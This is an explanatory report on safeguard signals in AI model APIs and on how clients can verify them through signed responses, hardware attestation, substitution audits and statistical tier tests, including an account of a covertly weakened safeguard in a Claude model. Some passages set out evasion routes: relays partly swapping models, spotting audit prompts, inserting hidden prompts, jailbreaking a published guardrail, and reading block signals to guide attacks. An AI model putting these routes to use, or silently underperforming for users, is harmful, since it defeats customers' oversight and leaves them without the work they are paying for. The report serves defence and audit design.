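The severity scale could also mislead a policy engine, because "High" in an Azure annotation describes a piece of text, while "High" in OpenAI's framework describes what a model could help someone do. None of Azure's four standard categories covers cyberattacks or biological weapons, so a response rated safe in all of them could still contain a working exploit.

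Azure also has an asynchronous mode, which sends text to the client without waiting for the filter. The filter's signal can arrive up to about 1,000 characters late. That may be acceptable in a chat window that can remove a sentence after displaying it, but an agent could already have acted on the text.

Google reports blocks differently in its two Gemini interfaces. In the older one, `generateContent`, the response contains a `promptFeedback` object, which has a `blockReason` if a filter blocked the prompt, as Google explained in late 2025. If a filter blocked the answer instead, `finishReason` and `safetyRatings` show this.

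Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists three reasons for blocking a prompt. `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` usually refers to child sexual abuse material and comes from a filter that customers can't adjust. Of the other two, one means that the reason is unspecified and the other means that it is something else. A response can therefore show that a filter blocked the prompt without identifying the policy involved.

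In the newer Interactions API, a block causes the whole call to fail with HTTP status 400, according to Google's *Safety settings*. Error monitoring will catch this, but 400 is also the standard code for a badly formed request, so a client has to check the error's contents to tell a safety block from a programming mistake.

### Refusals of Claude models on Bedrock

On Amazon Bedrock, Claude models return the same refusal fields as on Anthropic's own API. But Anthropic notes that Bedrock rejects the header for server-side fallback with a 400 error, so the client itself must send the declined request to another model.

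The client then has two separate responses, a refusal from Fable 5 and what may look like an ordinary answer from Opus 4.8. Someone who reads only the second can't tell that a classifier had already declined the same request. The client has to log the connection itself, for example by giving both requests the same task number.

Anthropic's software development kit can retry automatically on any platform. It adds a `fallback` block to the answer, like the one from server-side fallback. This means the client's own software, rather than the provider, may have written the block, so an investigator who finds one in a log needs to know which kind of fallback the company used.

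### Signals compared

The table summarises the main signals. The Codex row describes February 2026, and the other rows give the most recent documented behaviour.

| System | Sign that a safeguard acted | Which safeguard | Which model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, refusal | `stop_reason` is `refusal` | Policy area, or `null` | None; `model` names the one that declined |
| Anthropic, fallback | `fallback` block and `fallback_message` entry | Policy area, or `null` | `model`, or the block's `to` field when streaming |
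| Anthropic, sticky turn | `fallback_message` entry only | Not given | `model` |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity block | `cyber_policy` error | Cybersecurity, but not whether it concerns the request or the account | None |
| OpenAI, additional check passed | Possibly a delay | Not given | `model` |
| Codex, rerouting | `model/rerouted` notification | One fixed reason | `toModel` |
| Azure content filter | Error, or `finish_reason` is `content_filter` | Category and severity, if annotations are on | Sometimes only the deployment name |
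| Gemini, `generateContent` | `blockReason` or `finishReason` | A broad code or safety ratings | Sometimes only an alias |
| Gemini, Interactions API | HTTP 400 error | Status code doesn't show it | None |
| Claude on Bedrock | `stop_reason` is `refusal` | Policy area | A separate response, if the client retries |

### Nothing triggered or nothing active

Most of these signals appear only when a safeguard intervenes. If a response contains none of them, the safeguards may have checked the request and found nothing wrong, or they may not have been running. A company that requires strong safeguards has to distinguish these cases but usually can't.

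Gemini returns an empty `promptFeedback` object when no filter blocks the prompt, as a sample from Google Cloud shows. The object is therefore empty both when the adjustable filters pass a prompt and when they are off, which is the default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. A developer who never changed the settings could mistake the empty objects for evidence that these filters had approved every prompt.

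Even tutorial writers can misread a missing result. *Gemini API: Safety Quickstart*, a third-party guide, sets all the adjustable filters to be ignored and then prints the safety ratings, which come back as `undefined`. It explains that no category was triggered because the filters were ignored. But the code reads the ratings from `unsafe_response`, while the new answer is in `unsafe_response_1`, so the missing ratings may belong to a different answer. A reader couldn't tell this from the value `undefined` alone.

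Anthropic's API has the same ambiguity. `stop_details` is `null` when Fable 5's classifiers allow a request. By Anthropic's definition, it is also `null` for an ordinary answer from Opus 4.8, which Anthropic doesn't list among the models with these classifiers. After a fallback, a client can therefore receive a tool call from a model with weaker screening, and only the model's name in the response shows the difference.

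A long period without refusals is also weak evidence that a classifier isn't running. Suppose a classifier has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly flagging each of a company's ordinary requests, independently of the others. Even if it ran every time, the chance of seeing no refusals in 1,000 requests would be 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%. After 5,000 requests the chance would fall below 1%, and the lack of refusals would start to suggest that the classifier wasn't running. Few companies know their rate of false alarms, and it can change whenever the provider adjusts the classifier.

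Azure comes closest to solving the problem because its annotations can include a result for text that passed. It can also return a complete answer with a `content_filter_error`, which means the filter didn't work properly. A careful client should treat that answer as unfiltered, even though the call succeeded and nothing was blocked.

A provider could extend this idea by returning a status for every safeguard that is supposed to protect a deployment. Six values would cover the cases above:

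| Status | Meaning | Closest existing signal |
|---|---|---|
| `passed` | The safeguard ran and found nothing | Azure annotation with severity "safe" |
| `flagged` | It found something but its settings allowed the text | Azure annotation with a higher severity and `filtered` set to false |
| `blocked` | It stopped the request or answer | Anthropic's `refusal` |
| `failed` | It should have run but didn't finish | Azure's `content_filter_error` |
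| `off` | It was not active for this request | None |
| `pending` | It will check the exchange later | None |

A client could then allow a tool call only if the cybersecurity classifier returned `passed`, and block it if the status was `failed`, `off` or missing. The client would also need the classifier's version, since a `passed` result from a filter with a known jailbreak is much less reliable.

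The `pending` status is necessary for asynchronous monitors such as OpenAI's, because the provider may return a response before the monitor has reached a verdict. The provider would then have to supply the result later, through a notification or a lookup by response ID. Until then, a company could let its agent read files and run tests but make it wait before changing a production system.

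## How a client can check that the metadata is true

A client can require `passed` from every safeguard, but any program that handles the response can write that text. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays, intermediaries that resell access to other companies' models, often at a discount, in October 2026. Nine of them returned answers that differed measurably from those of the official API for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. Six of the nine still differed in a second round about two weeks later, although the model names in the responses mostly matched the ones requested.

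The table lists four kinds of assurance, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Assurance | What it shows | Whom the client must trust | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned field | What the last program to handle the response passed on | The provider and every intermediary | Whether anyone changed it, and whether it was ever true |
| Signed statement | That the holder of a particular key made this statement about this exchange | The provider, and the source of its public key | Whether the statement is true |
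| Hardware attestation | That particular software ran in protected hardware and produced this answer | The hardware maker, often the cloud operator, and whoever inspected the software | Whether the software does its job |
| Independent testing | How the deployment behaved on a sample of requests | The tester | Whether it behaves the same on other requests, for other callers or next week |

Testing, signatures and attestations can't be strictly ranked. Only testing measures whether safeguards work, but it describes a deployment in general. A signature or an attestation can cover the specific answer that a client is about to act on.

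### Labels that nobody checks

The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) was an earlier attempt to have software act on self-declared labels. Websites described their privacy practices in short codes, and Microsoft's Internet Explorer read the codes to decide whether to block a site's cookies. *Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) examined the codes of 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176, about a third. The faulty sites included 21 of the 100 most visited. Thousands had copied the same invalid code from advice on how to stop Internet Explorer from blocking their cookies. Under the browser's default settings, 98% of the invalid codes left cookies unblocked.

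Some of the errors were just typing mistakes. But the automated check looked for missing, invalid and contradictory codes, so it could not catch a well-formed code that was false.

A safeguard tier would create the same temptation to misreport, because an intermediary that honestly reports a weak tier loses business if client software admits only deployments with a strong one. Internet Explorer also let sites through on codes that it could not interpret, a mistake that a policy engine can avoid.

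The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools, lets a server attach annotations to the tools it offers, such as `readOnlyHint` for a tool that changes nothing and `destructiveHint` for one that may delete or overwrite data. The protocol's 2025 specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Otherwise, a malicious server could mark a file-deleting tool as read-only and bypass a rule requiring human approval for deletions. If the annotations are missing, the default is to assume that the tool may make changes and that those changes may be destructive.

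A policy engine can apply the same rule to safeguard labels, but it can still use an untrusted label to tighten restrictions. If an unknown relay reports that a classifier is off, the client loses little by believing the report and refusing to continue. The client should not relax any restriction based on the relay's report that the classifier is on.

### A signed response, step by step

With a digital signature, a client can detect changes that an intermediary makes. The provider signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, describes a way to add signatures to existing model APIs without altering the rest of the response. Suppose a coding agent calls GPT-6 Sol through a router and sets the access level to `standard`. Under a scheme like Guan's, the exchange would go as follows:

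1. The client generates a long random value, called a *nonce*, and adds it to the request. It also marks the signature as required, so a provider that can't sign should return an error instead of an unsigned answer.
2. The provider rewrites the request in a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order, and computes a hash of the request and the nonce together. Changing a single character would change the hash.
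3. The model answers, and the provider computes a hash of the whole response, including the fields for the model and the access level.
4. The provider puts both hashes, the nonce and the time into a record, signs the record and attaches it to the response.
5. The client recomputes both hashes from the request it sent and the response it received. It compares them with the record and checks the nonce, the time and the signature. If anything doesn't match, it runs none of the tool calls.

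The standard form is necessary because routers often reorder fields or change the spacing, which is harmless but would alter a hash of the raw bytes.

Each part of the record blocks a different trick:

| Part | What an intermediary could do without it |
|---|---|
| Request hash | Change the request, or return the answer to a different one |
| Response hash | Change a tool call, for example the file it edits |
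| Model ID | Get the answer from a cheaper model of the same provider and relabel it |
| Access level | Drop `standard` from the request, so that OpenAI's default applies Daybreak Blue, and then write `standard` into the response |
| Time | Present a record from before the provider changed its safeguards |
| Nonce | Replay an old answer, with its valid signature, when the client repeats a request |

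The nonce prevents replays that a time check alone would miss. If a client accepts any record less than a minute old, a router can replay an answer within that minute unless the client also accepts each nonce only once. The time is more useful later, when an investigator needs to know which safeguards were in force on the day the record was made.

An older signature format from Phala, which hosts models in protected hardware, shows why the nonce matters. The signature covers only the hashes of the request and response, so if a client sent exactly the same request twice, the first response and its signature would also match the second request. Phala now tells new clients to check a fuller receipt.

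The provider can choose which parts of a response to sign. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which the provider signs only the tool calls and the reason the model stopped, together with a hash of the request and the position in the conversation. Routers can then reformat the rest of the response without breaking the signature. In their tests, the scheme rejected every altered tool call and no unaltered ones. It added 0.0167% to the response time, which is too little to be a good reason not to sign.

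Luo and colleagues' scheme leaves the fields that identify the model unsigned. A router could change `model` in the response without breaking the signature, and the same would be true of `access_programs`. The scheme stops an intermediary from changing what the agent does, which is probably the most dangerous kind of tampering. But a policy engine that uses the model and access level to make decisions needs those fields signed too.

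### Missing signatures, keys and streams

A router can also remove the signature, which defeats the scheme if the client then accepts the response as an ordinary unsigned one. Luo and colleagues therefore install the signing policy for each route with the client software, which rejects any response that should have a signature but doesn't.

The client also needs to get the public key without going through the router, which could substitute its own key and sign any metadata with it. Guan has providers publish their keys at a fixed address on their own domains, but a client still has to keep a list of the signers it trusts, because a valid signature proves only which company signed the metadata.

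For streamed answers, Guan links the hashes in a chain. Each new value combines the previous one with a hash of the next piece and its position, so nobody can remove, add or reorder pieces without changing the final value. The signature over the complete answer comes at the end. If a client already holds tool calls until the stream ends to deal with fallbacks, it can check the signature then.

NanoGPT's *TEE verification*, a reseller's guide to signed receipts, warns that a client can't verify a stream that was cut off. In NanoGPT's tests, one supplier's receipts disappeared within a day, so a company that wants evidence for a later investigation has to fetch and store each receipt immediately.

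Some changes made before a request reaches the model are legitimate, such as a gateway removing personal data from prompts. In Guan's design, the gateway signs a receipt stating that it changed the request and listing the request's hashes from before and after. The client decides which gateways may do this. Microsoft could use a similar receipt to connect an Azure deployment name to the model version behind it.

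### What a signature cannot settle

Guan notes that a signature does not prove which weights produced an answer, that no hidden prompt was present, or that the provider was honest about anything beyond the signed record. OpenAI could sign `standard` for an answer it produced under reduced safeguards, whether by mistake or on purpose, and all of the client's checks would still pass.

Signing would still help the customer in a dispute. An unsigned log entry is weak evidence because the customer could have written it. With a signed record, the customer can show a third party what the provider stated about a particular answer, and the provider can't attribute that statement to the router.

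Customers mostly can't get such records yet. Wu and colleagues found that none of the ordinary relay APIs they tested supported provider signatures or attested forwarding.

### Attestation in protected hardware

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE), or enclave, is an isolated area of a computer in which code can run without the machine's operator being able to read or change it. *Attestation* is a statement, signed with a key that the hardware or cloud platform protects, about which code is running there. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system that uses it to prove that an agent's developer ran a particular guardrail. They deployed it on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves:

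1. The developer publishes the code of a wrapper program. The program contains the guardrail code and mediates everything that goes into or comes out of the agent.
2. The enclave loads the program and computes a hash of it, called the *measurement*. The developer then loads the agent, which can stay secret.
3. For each request, the program runs the agent under the guardrail and computes a hash of the request and the response.
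4. The platform signs a document that contains the measurement and this hash.
5. The user checks the signature, compares the measurement with one computed from the published code, and recomputes the hash from the request and the response.

To test the user's check, Jin and colleagues altered the guardrail's code in ten runs, one byte of the signed document in 100, and the response in another 100. The check detected every change. The cryptography should guarantee this, so the result mainly shows that they implemented it correctly.

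Producing the document took about 98 milliseconds and checking it took about 5. The enclave added more delay, increasing the time to run the guardrail and produce the agent's response by 25% to 38%, depending on the task, with a reported average of 34%. That may be acceptable for a chatbot, but it would add up for an agent that makes hundreds of calls. The enclave also needed a server with much more memory, which cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104.

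Both models ran outside the enclave. The agent used GPT-5.1 through an external API, and for the content-safety tests the wrapper called the guardrail model, Llama Guard 3, through OpenRouter. The attestation therefore showed that the published code had requested a verdict from Llama Guard, but not which model had answered. The original problem remained, now in the wrapper's call to OpenRouter rather than in the user's own call.

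A provider can avoid this by running the model itself inside protected hardware, where the overhead can be much lower. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, served a small Llama model from one Nvidia H100 chip with and without protection. When the chip handled one request at a time, protection cut output per second by about 15%. With 64 requests at once, which is closer to how a busy provider works, the loss was under 3%, although users waited 16% longer for the first part of the answer. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured losses of 4% to 8% on the same type of chip, with smaller losses for larger workloads.

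Configuration can matter more than the hardware. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a performance loss on Nvidia's newer B200 chips of about 1% to 3% with well-configured software and 30% to 40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in the low figure, but they also published the high one.

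### Who checks the measurement

A measurement is useful only if the client knows which software it belongs to. Users of Jin and colleagues' system could compute the expected measurement from public code. OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to publish their serving software, let alone their weights, but they could let an outside auditor inspect the software and publish the expected measurement. The client would then have to trust the auditor's inspection, and the auditor would have to repeat it after every update.

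The client also has to do the comparison itself or have someone independent do it. NEAR AI (2026), a cloud company, says that in most deployments the operator of the machines also checks the attestation evidence and gives the customer only the result. NEAR AI was announcing a product that has Intel do this check, so it had a reason to stress the problem. The problem is still real, because the customer has to take the operator's word for the result, just as with an unsigned metadata field.

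Phala's *Verify signature* describes a stricter procedure for a service already in use. The client requests a fresh attestation that includes its own nonce, checks the software's measurements, and opens an encrypted connection tied to a key in that attestation. It sends the prompt only after these steps succeed, so any confidential source code stays with the client until then. Afterwards, the client fetches a signed receipt and compares its hashes with the exact request and response.

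Each service currently has its own format. The Attested Inference Receipt, a draft published through the IETF (2026) in July, would put the model's identity, hashes of the request and response, and a link to the hardware evidence into one standard record. Third parties could check this record without access to the platform that produced it.

A client that relies on attestation still has to trust the chip maker and often the cloud company. Anyone who extracted a signing key from the hardware could forge attestations for software that never ran.

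### A classifier can run and still fail

Proof that a classifier ran does not show how accurate it is. In Jin and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3 missed 46% of the unsafe examples. Even a perfect attestation would have given a client cryptographic proof of a `passed` verdict on those examples. Of the examples the classifier marked as unsafe, 41% were harmless.

Publishing the guardrail's code lets a dishonest developer download it, test jailbreaks until one works, and then present a valid proof with the harmful answer. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising their system as proof of safety.

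Attestation is much more useful when combined with a test of the safeguard tier. The testers could publish the measurement of the software they attacked, and the client could compare it with the measurement in each attestation. If the provider updated the classifier, the measurements would differ, so the client could detect the change even if the provider didn't announce it.

### Audits for substituted models

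Without signatures or attestation, a client can only study how an endpoint behaves. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test in which the client sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets of answers could come from the same source. The test compares answers position by position and counts how often they match. It flags the endpoint if its answers match the trusted copy's much less often than answers within each set match each other.

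Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves, for example by storing the weights at lower precision to save memory. With 25 prompts and about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median *power* of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, and 11 failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

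A failed test doesn't prove that a company swapped the model, since lower precision or a badly implemented setting can also change the answers. But some of the differences were large. On one task, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

Cai and colleagues then examined how a dishonest provider could evade such tests. The simplest way is to use a substitute model for only some of the answers. When a lower-precision version supplied a fifth of them, model equality testing detected the substitution about 5% of the time, which is also how often it would flag an honest provider. Classifiers trained to tell lower-precision models from the originals by their text did no better than chance. Asking the model for its name failed too, because a hidden instruction can make it give a different name. A provider could also recognise well-known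 test questions and send only those to the real model.

Checking for identical answers works no better. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several APIs with randomness switched off, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies of the same models. This further weakens the Google forum team's inference about `gemini-flash-latest`.

Newer tests are better at detecting partial substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, runs the claimed model locally and calculates how surprising each returned answer would be if that model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to make all answers somewhat more or less surprising, so the method first adjusts for this. It then counts the answers that are still very surprising, because those may come from another model.

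When a substitute model answered 10% of 200 requests, *API-TAIL* had at least 69% power to detect it in 13 of 16 settings. On each of 26 endpoints with no substitution, it raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits. Adapted versions of two older tests, including model equality testing, had no power in the same comparison. In one setting, however, *API-TAIL* missed an older Qwen release from the developer's own platform every time at 10% substitution and nearly every time at 25%.

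The method also needs the model's weights, so it can't be used on closed models like Astra and Fable 5. For those, an auditor can compare an intermediary with the official API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this for unofficial resellers used in 187 academic papers. Of 24 endpoints from three resellers, 11 failed a test that identifies models by their style of answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API, but about 37% through the resellers.

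The safety results of Zhang and colleagues matter more for a risk rule. Models accessed through the resellers sometimes had lower harmfulness scores than those accessed through the official API, and sometimes had scores nearly twice as high. A safeguard tier measured on the official API may therefore not hold for a customer who uses the same model name through a reseller.

Wu and colleagues tested each relay with 27 factual questions that the real model usually answers correctly and cheaper models usually miss, asking each question five times per model. The test flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more. A gap that large could arise by chance about 7% of the time, so a higher price is weak evidence that a relay serves the real model.

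In their simulations, the test's detection rate depended heavily on the substitute. It detected the substitution every time when Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Opus 5 in a quarter of the answers, but only 4% of the time when GPT-6 Luna replaced Astra in the same share. Both figures are optimistic, because the team chose the questions using answers from the same substitutes. Results also changed over time, as 7 of 35 combinations of relay and model gained or lost a flag in the second round.

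Two of their other checks need no statistics. For one question, the official API counted 36 input tokens (pieces of text), while two relays reported 4,416. The relays may have added a hidden prompt of more than 4,000 tokens, which could change what the model refuses, or they may have reported a false count. In the other check, four relays returned tool calls that the request had forbidden, so the client has to enforce its own tool permissions.

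Audits of this kind are cheap enough to repeat. *KBF* (2026), which introduced the type of factual question that Wu and colleagues used, puts the cost for Astra at about $0.67. But a determined seller can prepare for them. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites work in which researchers trained a weaker model to pass as a stronger one.

All the audits of closed models use the official API as the reference, so they can detect substitution by a reseller but not by the provider. If OpenAI itself answered some Astra requests with another model, the reference would change along with the endpoint being tested.

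### How many prompts a tier test needs

An audit of the model's identity doesn't test its safeguards. To check a declared tier, a tester could send risky requests to the deployment and to another one known to have standard safeguards, and compare how often each complies. If the true compliance rates are p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, the number of prompts needed for each deployment is approximately:

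n = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup>

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Suppose a model complies with 1.5% of advanced requests like those in OpenAI's refusal benchmark under standard safeguards, and with 2.0% under slightly reduced ones. The part in square brackets is then 0.034375 and the squared difference is 0.000025, so the tester needs about 10,800 prompts for each deployment.

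Now suppose the second deployment runs a model trained to accept such requests, which complies with 95% of them. The formula gives less than one prompt because its approximation breaks down here. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, detects the difference about 96% of the time with five prompts per deployment and about 77% of the time with four.

A client can therefore easily tell whether it has reached a model like GPT-5.6-Cyber instead of an ordinary one. But a small loosening of the safeguards is very hard to detect, even though it would raise successful attacks by a third in this example.

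Choosing prompts that the two deployments treat very differently can greatly reduce the number needed. If standard safeguards allowed 60% of everyday defensive requests and Daybreak Blue allowed 80%, about 80 prompts for each deployment would be enough. If the provider published the exact rate for standard safeguards, the tester could skip the comparison group, and the first example would need about 5,100 prompts in total instead of 21,600.

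Repeating prompts helps much less than adding new ones, because the formula only holds for independent results. A model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again, so sending 100 prompts 108 times each gives much less information than sending 10,800 different prompts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their calculations, where they treat five answers to the same question as independent.

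A tester can use fewer prompts by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but this requires a suitable test. With an ordinary test, someone who checks after every answer will eventually find a "significant" difference even where none exists. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses tests that remain valid however often the tester checks, and sometimes reaches a conclusion after only 20 observations. Small differences still require many more prompts. To distinguish a rate of 1.5% from one of 2.0%, even an ideal test of this kind would need roughly 4,000 prompts on average, assuming that the tester knew both rates in advance.

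A customer who sent thousands of exploit requests might also lose access under OpenAI's rules on suspicious activity. A test of this size therefore needs the provider's consent, or an auditor with a legal right to run it. But asking for consent can reveal the tester's account to the provider, which could then apply stricter safeguards to it than to other accounts.

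## What disclosure gives attackers and what secrecy costs users

Metadata that helps a customer enforce rules can also help someone get past a model's safeguards. In June 2026, partly for this reason, Anthropic hid one of Claude Fable 5's safeguards from the people it affected. It reversed the decision a day later.

### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the launch announcement listed classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train another model). In all three areas, Opus 4.8 would answer instead of Fable 5, and Anthropic would tell the user.

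A fourth safeguard appeared only in the 319-page system card. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original passage. The safeguard covered "frontier LLM development", such as building systems that train large language models or designing AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective without telling the user. The passage mentioned methods such as altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran (*steering vectors*), and fine-tuning a small number of weights.

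Client software probably could not have detected the hidden safeguard. Fable 5 did not hand these requests to another model, so the response would still have named `claude-fable-5`. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), a developer guide that Anthropic published on launch day, lists no refusal category for this kind of work. Some press reports, including *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), instead describe the safeguard as a switch to a weaker model, which a client could have detected by comparing model names.

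Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It could have affected those organisations heavily. If each sent an average amount of traffic, Anthropic would have weakened roughly 30% or more of their answers (0.03 divided by 0.1). If each sent ten times the average, which seems more likely for AI developers, the share would have been roughly 3% or more.

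Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives two reasons for restricting this work. The company worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to build competing models, but a technical measure would also apply to developers who ignored the ban.

The objections began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, calling the covert loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to the restriction itself. He argued that Anthropic could keep using its best model for AI research while holding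 others back, so AI would advance anyway and power would become more concentrated.

On 10 June Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. The API now uses the `frontier_llm` refusal category for this. Anthropic kept the restriction, so the change did not address Howard's objection.

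### The case for silence

In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said an invisible safeguard could be targeted more narrowly, so it could release the model sooner with very few false positives.

A visible block can help attackers, because some automated attacks work by trial and error and the block shows which attempts have failed. The LessWrong post argues that a slightly worse answer is much harder to recognise as a failure. In the comments, one reader predicted that a capable state would detect the weakened answers within hours. Another replied that someone who had never seen the model's full-strength answers would have nothing to compare them with. That is fair, but an AI laboratory can often judge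 training code by running it.

The post also asks why, if silence is more robust, Anthropic didn't use it for cybersecurity and biology, where misuse could do more damage. One good reason is that a silently weakened answer can itself be dangerous. Suppose a company asks Fable 5 to look for security holes in its software, and a hidden safeguard keeps the model from finding them. The company may believe the clean report and release the software. If it had received a refusal, it would have known to use another tool.

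A policy engine would also miss a weakened tool call if the provider didn't disclose the weakening. The call would come from a permitted model at the correct access level, with no sign of a refusal, so the client would run it.

Users can't report false alarms that they can't see, so the provider loses an important source of corrections. One commenter on the LessWrong post was moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning preprint. The safeguards had become visible by then, so the commenter saw a notice. The work was good enough that the commenter would not otherwise have noticed the switch.

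The uncertainty also affected people the safeguard may never have touched. The post's author and many of their friends in AI safety research couldn't tell whether their work would trigger it, and were extremely hesitant to use Fable 5 at all. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reports another complaint, that users might have paid for a model that didn't do what they expected.

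Hidden safeguards also make test results harder to interpret. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Anthropic could explain the gap because 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts had triggered a refusal and continued on Opus 4.8. An outside tester could also count those fallbacks. If Anthropic had silently weakened the answers instead, the tester would have seen only a lower score.

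The main advantage of secrecy may also have been short-lived. When Anthropic made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives. By 24 September, Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* listed `frontier_llm` among the categories with low volumes of false positives. Anthropic didn't publish a rate, and the volume may be low partly because few customers do this kind of work. Still, the low volume suggests that Anthropic could have avoided most of the trouble by releasing the model a few months later or by accepting more false positives at first.

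### What each field gives away

A public list of safeguard tiers could direct attackers to the weakest service. Someone planning a cyberattack needs only one capable model with poor safeguards, and a list that also gave each model's capability class would show where to find it. The danger comes from publishing both, since weak safeguards on a model that can't do much harm are of little use to an attacker.

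A list of services' safeguards would help attackers more when weakly protected services are hard to find without one. Listing an open-weight model as unprotected tells attackers little, since they can remove its safeguards anyway. A list would save them more effort with hosted models, where testing costs money and can get an account banned. There is little direct evidence on whether attackers compare services in this way.

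Leaving weak services off the list wouldn't hide them for long. If most providers published a tier, people would reasonably assume that those with an empty field had something to hide. Client software that fails closed would also treat an empty field like a weak tier.

Withdrawing a tier is riskier than publishing one. If a provider withdraws a tier as soon as it learns of a serious jailbreak, it reveals to everyone that the deployment has an unfixed weakness. Only customers need to know at once, so the provider could notify them directly and update any public list after the fix. Short expiry dates would also help, because tiers would often lapse for routine reasons, so a lapse would reveal less.

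A reason attached to a refusal gives feedback on what the classifier detected. A broad category is of little use to an attacker, because someone asking for malware already knows that the request concerns cybersecurity, but it is much more useful to a customer whose harmless request was misread. A numerical score would help an attacker more, because it would show whether one blocked attempt had come closer to succeeding than another. The exact words that triggered the classifier would reveal even more.

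The statuses that would most help a policy engine, such as `off` and `failed`, could also help an attacker. A caller who receives an answer marked `failed` learns that a classifier has stopped working and that now is a good time to try something forbidden. When a classifier for the most serious harms fails, the provider should return an error instead of an answer. Nobody then gets an unscreened answer, so knowing about the failure doesn't help an attacker.

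An access-level field can identify valuable accounts. If a log shows that a project uses Daybreak Red, a thief who reads the log knows that the project's key gives access with reduced safeguards. Hiding the field would only partly solve this, because some model names reveal the same information. For example, Anthropic offers `claude-mythos-5-2` only to organisations it has verified, so any successful request to that model shows that the account belongs to one of them.

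Making a stolen key less useful is more effective than leaving its access level out of records. On 5 November Anthropic introduced a beta setting that refuses requests from internet addresses not on the customer's own list. Customers who use it can keep the access level in their records, where an investigator may need it, with less risk if a key leaks.

### Broad categories and restricted detail

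Anthropic already uses broad categories instead of scores to explain refusals. When it first documented the category field, the only values were `cyber`, `bio` and `null`, and it has since added three more. A provider can therefore give customers useful reasons without publishing what its classifiers measure. Broad categories don't necessarily stop attackers, though. The UK's AI Security Institute jailbroke Fable 5 within hours despite them.

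A provider can also give more detail to customers it has identified. In October 2026 Anthropic began letting platforms and resellers create a profile for each of their end customers. A platform can look up `enforcement_status` to see whether Anthropic has restricted or banned one of its customers, and this information is not shared with the public.

However, an account alone is weak proof of identity. Anthropic describes distillation campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts. If any new account could see detailed safeguard data, the people running those campaigns could see it too. The provider should show that data only to organisations whose identity it has checked. OpenAI does such a check before granting Daybreak access.

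Outside testers can receive much more. Anthropic gives some of them versions of a model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and it publishes broad findings from internal and external tests. For Fable 5, it concluded that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Customers can take this finding into account, and attackers learn almost nothing from it. But a company that summarizes tests of its own product chooses the wording, so outside testers should be free to publish their own ratings.

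### Delayed reports and rate limits

Aggregate reports reveal the least, but they can also be too vague to help. The January edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, and the July edition lists 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many. Misuse may have grown, detection may have improved, or a few campaigns may have opened huge numbers of fake accounts. The totals don't show which of these happened, and knowing wouldn't help a client decide whether to run a tool call.

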